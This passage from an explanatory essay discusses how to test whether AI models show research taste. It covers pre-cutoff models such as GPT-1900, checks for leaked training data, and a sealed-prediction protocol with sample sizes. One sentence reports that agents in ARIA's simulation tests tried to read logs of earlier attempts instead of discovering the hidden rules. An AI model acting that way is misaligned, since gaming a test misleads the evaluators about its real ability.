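| At least one | 45 | 73 |
| At least four | 24 | 10 or 11 |
| All eight | 3 | Almost none |

Of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 Pro made 24 of these choices and GPT-OSS-120B made 29, and they agreed on 21. The models may share a bias, or the borrowed step may have been better in some pairs, in which case good judges would agree.

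Trehan and Chopra then asked seven of the models to predict which step the authors would choose. A model that could predict the authors' preference but had chosen differently should have switched to the authors' step. The models did so in only 11 of 157 cases. In 114 cases the model still picked the borrowed step, and in the rest its answer depended on the order of the options. Most of the apparent dissent therefore reflected a failure to predict what the authors wanted. A developer looking for contrarian judgement should ask both questions, because a departure from the consensus is deliberate only if the model can predict the consensus.

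People disagreed with the authors fairly often too. In a pilot study, ten participants, most with a few years' experience in machine learning, chose the authors' direction 61% of the time. One paper's authors are also only a small part of the field, and nobody pursued both directions to see which was better.

### Models that know only the past

One could test a model without waiting years for outcomes by training it on old text and checking it against discoveries that have already happened. This would give credit for ideas that took decades to win acceptance. The best-known proposal comes from Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. He suggested training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915 (Asia Business Daily, *DeepMind CEO*). *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a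 similar test for known breakthroughs in general. Wolf suggested testing a model on a recent discovery it should not know yet, which would avoid training a new model on old books.

Several suitable models now exist. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on text from before 1931. GPT-1900 is smaller, and its developer used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason about observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model's web page, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, reports a score of 0.58 on a physics evaluation and a better result for a later version.

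The result is interesting, but someone who knew the answers chose the observations. Physicists in 1900 had many unexplained results, and a large part of good taste was recognising which of them would overturn physics. General relativity would be harder still, because few observations called for a new theory of gravity. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses general relativity as a case study to argue that language models lack a mechanism for inventing new explanations. This is a position paper, and a clean test on old text could prove it wrong.

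Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. A modern editor's footnote in a scanned book could give away a discovery. According to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of GPT-1900 was trained on some text from after 1900, and the developer had to train a separate version without it.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses two checks for such leaks, based on 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. The first measures how surprising a description of each event is to the model, which should increase for events after the training cutoff. The second asks the model about each event, and a correct answer about a later event suggests a leak. The first check can miss leaks. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of models trained on classical Chinese, found that surprise also rose after 1840 for models whose training text continued past that year, including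 one whose training collection contained the test text.

Telling a current model to ignore everything after a certain date is much less work, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. The problem is worst when that knowledge is related to the question only through cause and effect. A model could favour the right answer without mentioning a later event.

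Invented worlds are another way to avoid leaks, since no book describes their laws. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) registered its plans in advance and tested models on alternative physics. In tests by ARIA (2026), the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, agents had to discover the hidden rules of a simulation, but some tried to read the logs of earlier attempts instead. An invented world also has no scientific community, so these tests cannot show whether an agent is ahead of a consensus.

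Rediscovering general relativity would prove that a model can reach a great idea, but not that the model would have chosen to pursue it. Suppose a model trained on text up to 1911 writes 10,000 theories and one of them is general relativity. A modern examiner would recognise it immediately, but a physicist in 1911 would have had to choose among all 10,000. A fair test would make the model commit to a few directions, then count its failures as well as its successes.

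### A test with sealed predictions

A better test would record the model's bets and the field's opinion on the same day, then pay to find out who was right. It could work like this:

1. The developer stops training the model and has it name many directions it would back. For each one, the model gives a specific result, a deadline and a probability.
2. An outside organisation keeps these predictions sealed. It publishes a cryptographic hash of each, a short code that doesn't reveal the text but would no longer fit if anyone changed a word.
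3. A panel of researchers, sworn to secrecy, estimates each idea's chance of success without knowing where it came from. The test keeps only ideas that the panel considers unlikely, for instance those below 10%.
4. The organisers build a control group by drawing other ideas at random from a large pool. They choose ideas from the same area with similar costs and similar panel estimates.
5. Independent teams receive the same funding to test the ideas in both groups, and do not know which group an idea belongs to.
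6. The organisers survey the field every year to see whether its opinion of each idea has changed.

The control group matters because the panel could be too pessimistic about everything. Even if 5% of the model's unpopular bets succeed, random unpopular ideas might succeed just as often. Funding both groups also produces results that the published record lacks, because nobody would otherwise have tested these ideas.

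Success rates show whether the model can pick good unpopular ideas, and lead time shows how early it picks them. If *t*(model) is the date of the sealed prediction and *t*(field) is the date when most of the field first rates the idea as likely to succeed, then

lead time = *t*(field) − *t*(model).

If a prediction is sealed in January 2027 and the field accepts it in July 2030, its lead time is three and a half years. Some good ideas will still be unpopular when the study ends, and their lead times are unknown but long. Leaving them out would make the model look less far ahead than it was, so the organisers should compare how many successful ideas in each group the field had accepted after one year, two years and so on.

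Funding the tests complicates this measure, because a successful experiment may persuade the field sooner. The organisers could keep all results secret until the end, but that would delay useful discoveries. They could also leave a random part of each group unfunded and observe when the field reaches those ideas on its own.

### How many bets the test needs

Suppose 5% of the model's bets succeed and 2% of the random ones do. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be these two rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

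*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

bets, which comes to 585. The test would then expect about 29 successes in the model's group and 12 in the control group. The table shows how the number changes with the model's success rate. The last column assumes 103.4 hours of work per idea, as in the study by Wen and colleagues, and a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Model's success rate | Random ideas' success rate | Bets per group | Work for both groups |
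|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | About 3,820 | 395 person-years |
| 5% | 2% | About 585 | 60 person-years |
| 10% | 2% | About 134 | 14 person-years |
| 20% | 2% | About 44 | 5 person-years |

Sixty person-years is a lot for one test of one model, but a large AI company could afford it. In machine learning, AI agents could do much of the work. Claude Opus 5.5's attempts in *TasteVal* cost an average of $282 per idea, and at that rate testing all 1,170 ideas would cost about $330,000. The same test in biology or materials science would cost far more and take much longer.

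The formula also assumes that the bets are independent, but a model's top ideas are often variations of one another. If its bets came in clusters of five whose outcomes had a correlation of 0.5, the variance of its success rate would triple, and each group would need about 1,410 bets. The organisers should remove near-duplicates before spending any money.

A single spectacular success would be weak evidence, though it would attract more attention than a difference between success rates of 5% and 2%. Among 585 random unpopular ideas with a 2% success rate, about a dozen should succeed, and anyone could call the best of them visionary afterwards.

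### Predictions that fulfil themselves

The predictions need to stay sealed because publishing them could help them come true. If a leading AI company announced that its best model favoured a neglected approach to batteries, some researchers would switch to that approach and funders might follow. Papers and citations on it would increase even if it were no good, so the model would score well on any test that compares its proposals with later papers.

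Experiments only partly protect a test from the effects of publicity. Publicity can't make a false theory true, but it can attract funding for more attempts at something difficult. If each attempt at a feasible method has an independent 5% chance of success, one team will probably fail, while 20 teams have a 64% chance of at least one success. The model's prediction would then appear correct even though announcing it had caused the success. Similarly, a published prediction that a direction will fail could drive away the people who might have made it work.

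Sealed predictions can still influence the field if researchers can use the same model. A scientist who asks it what to work on may receive one of the sealed ideas, and if thousands of scientists ask, the model could gradually move the field towards its own predictions. The developer could run the test on a model that it never releases, but other companies' models may have learned similar preferences and may be giving scientists the same advice.
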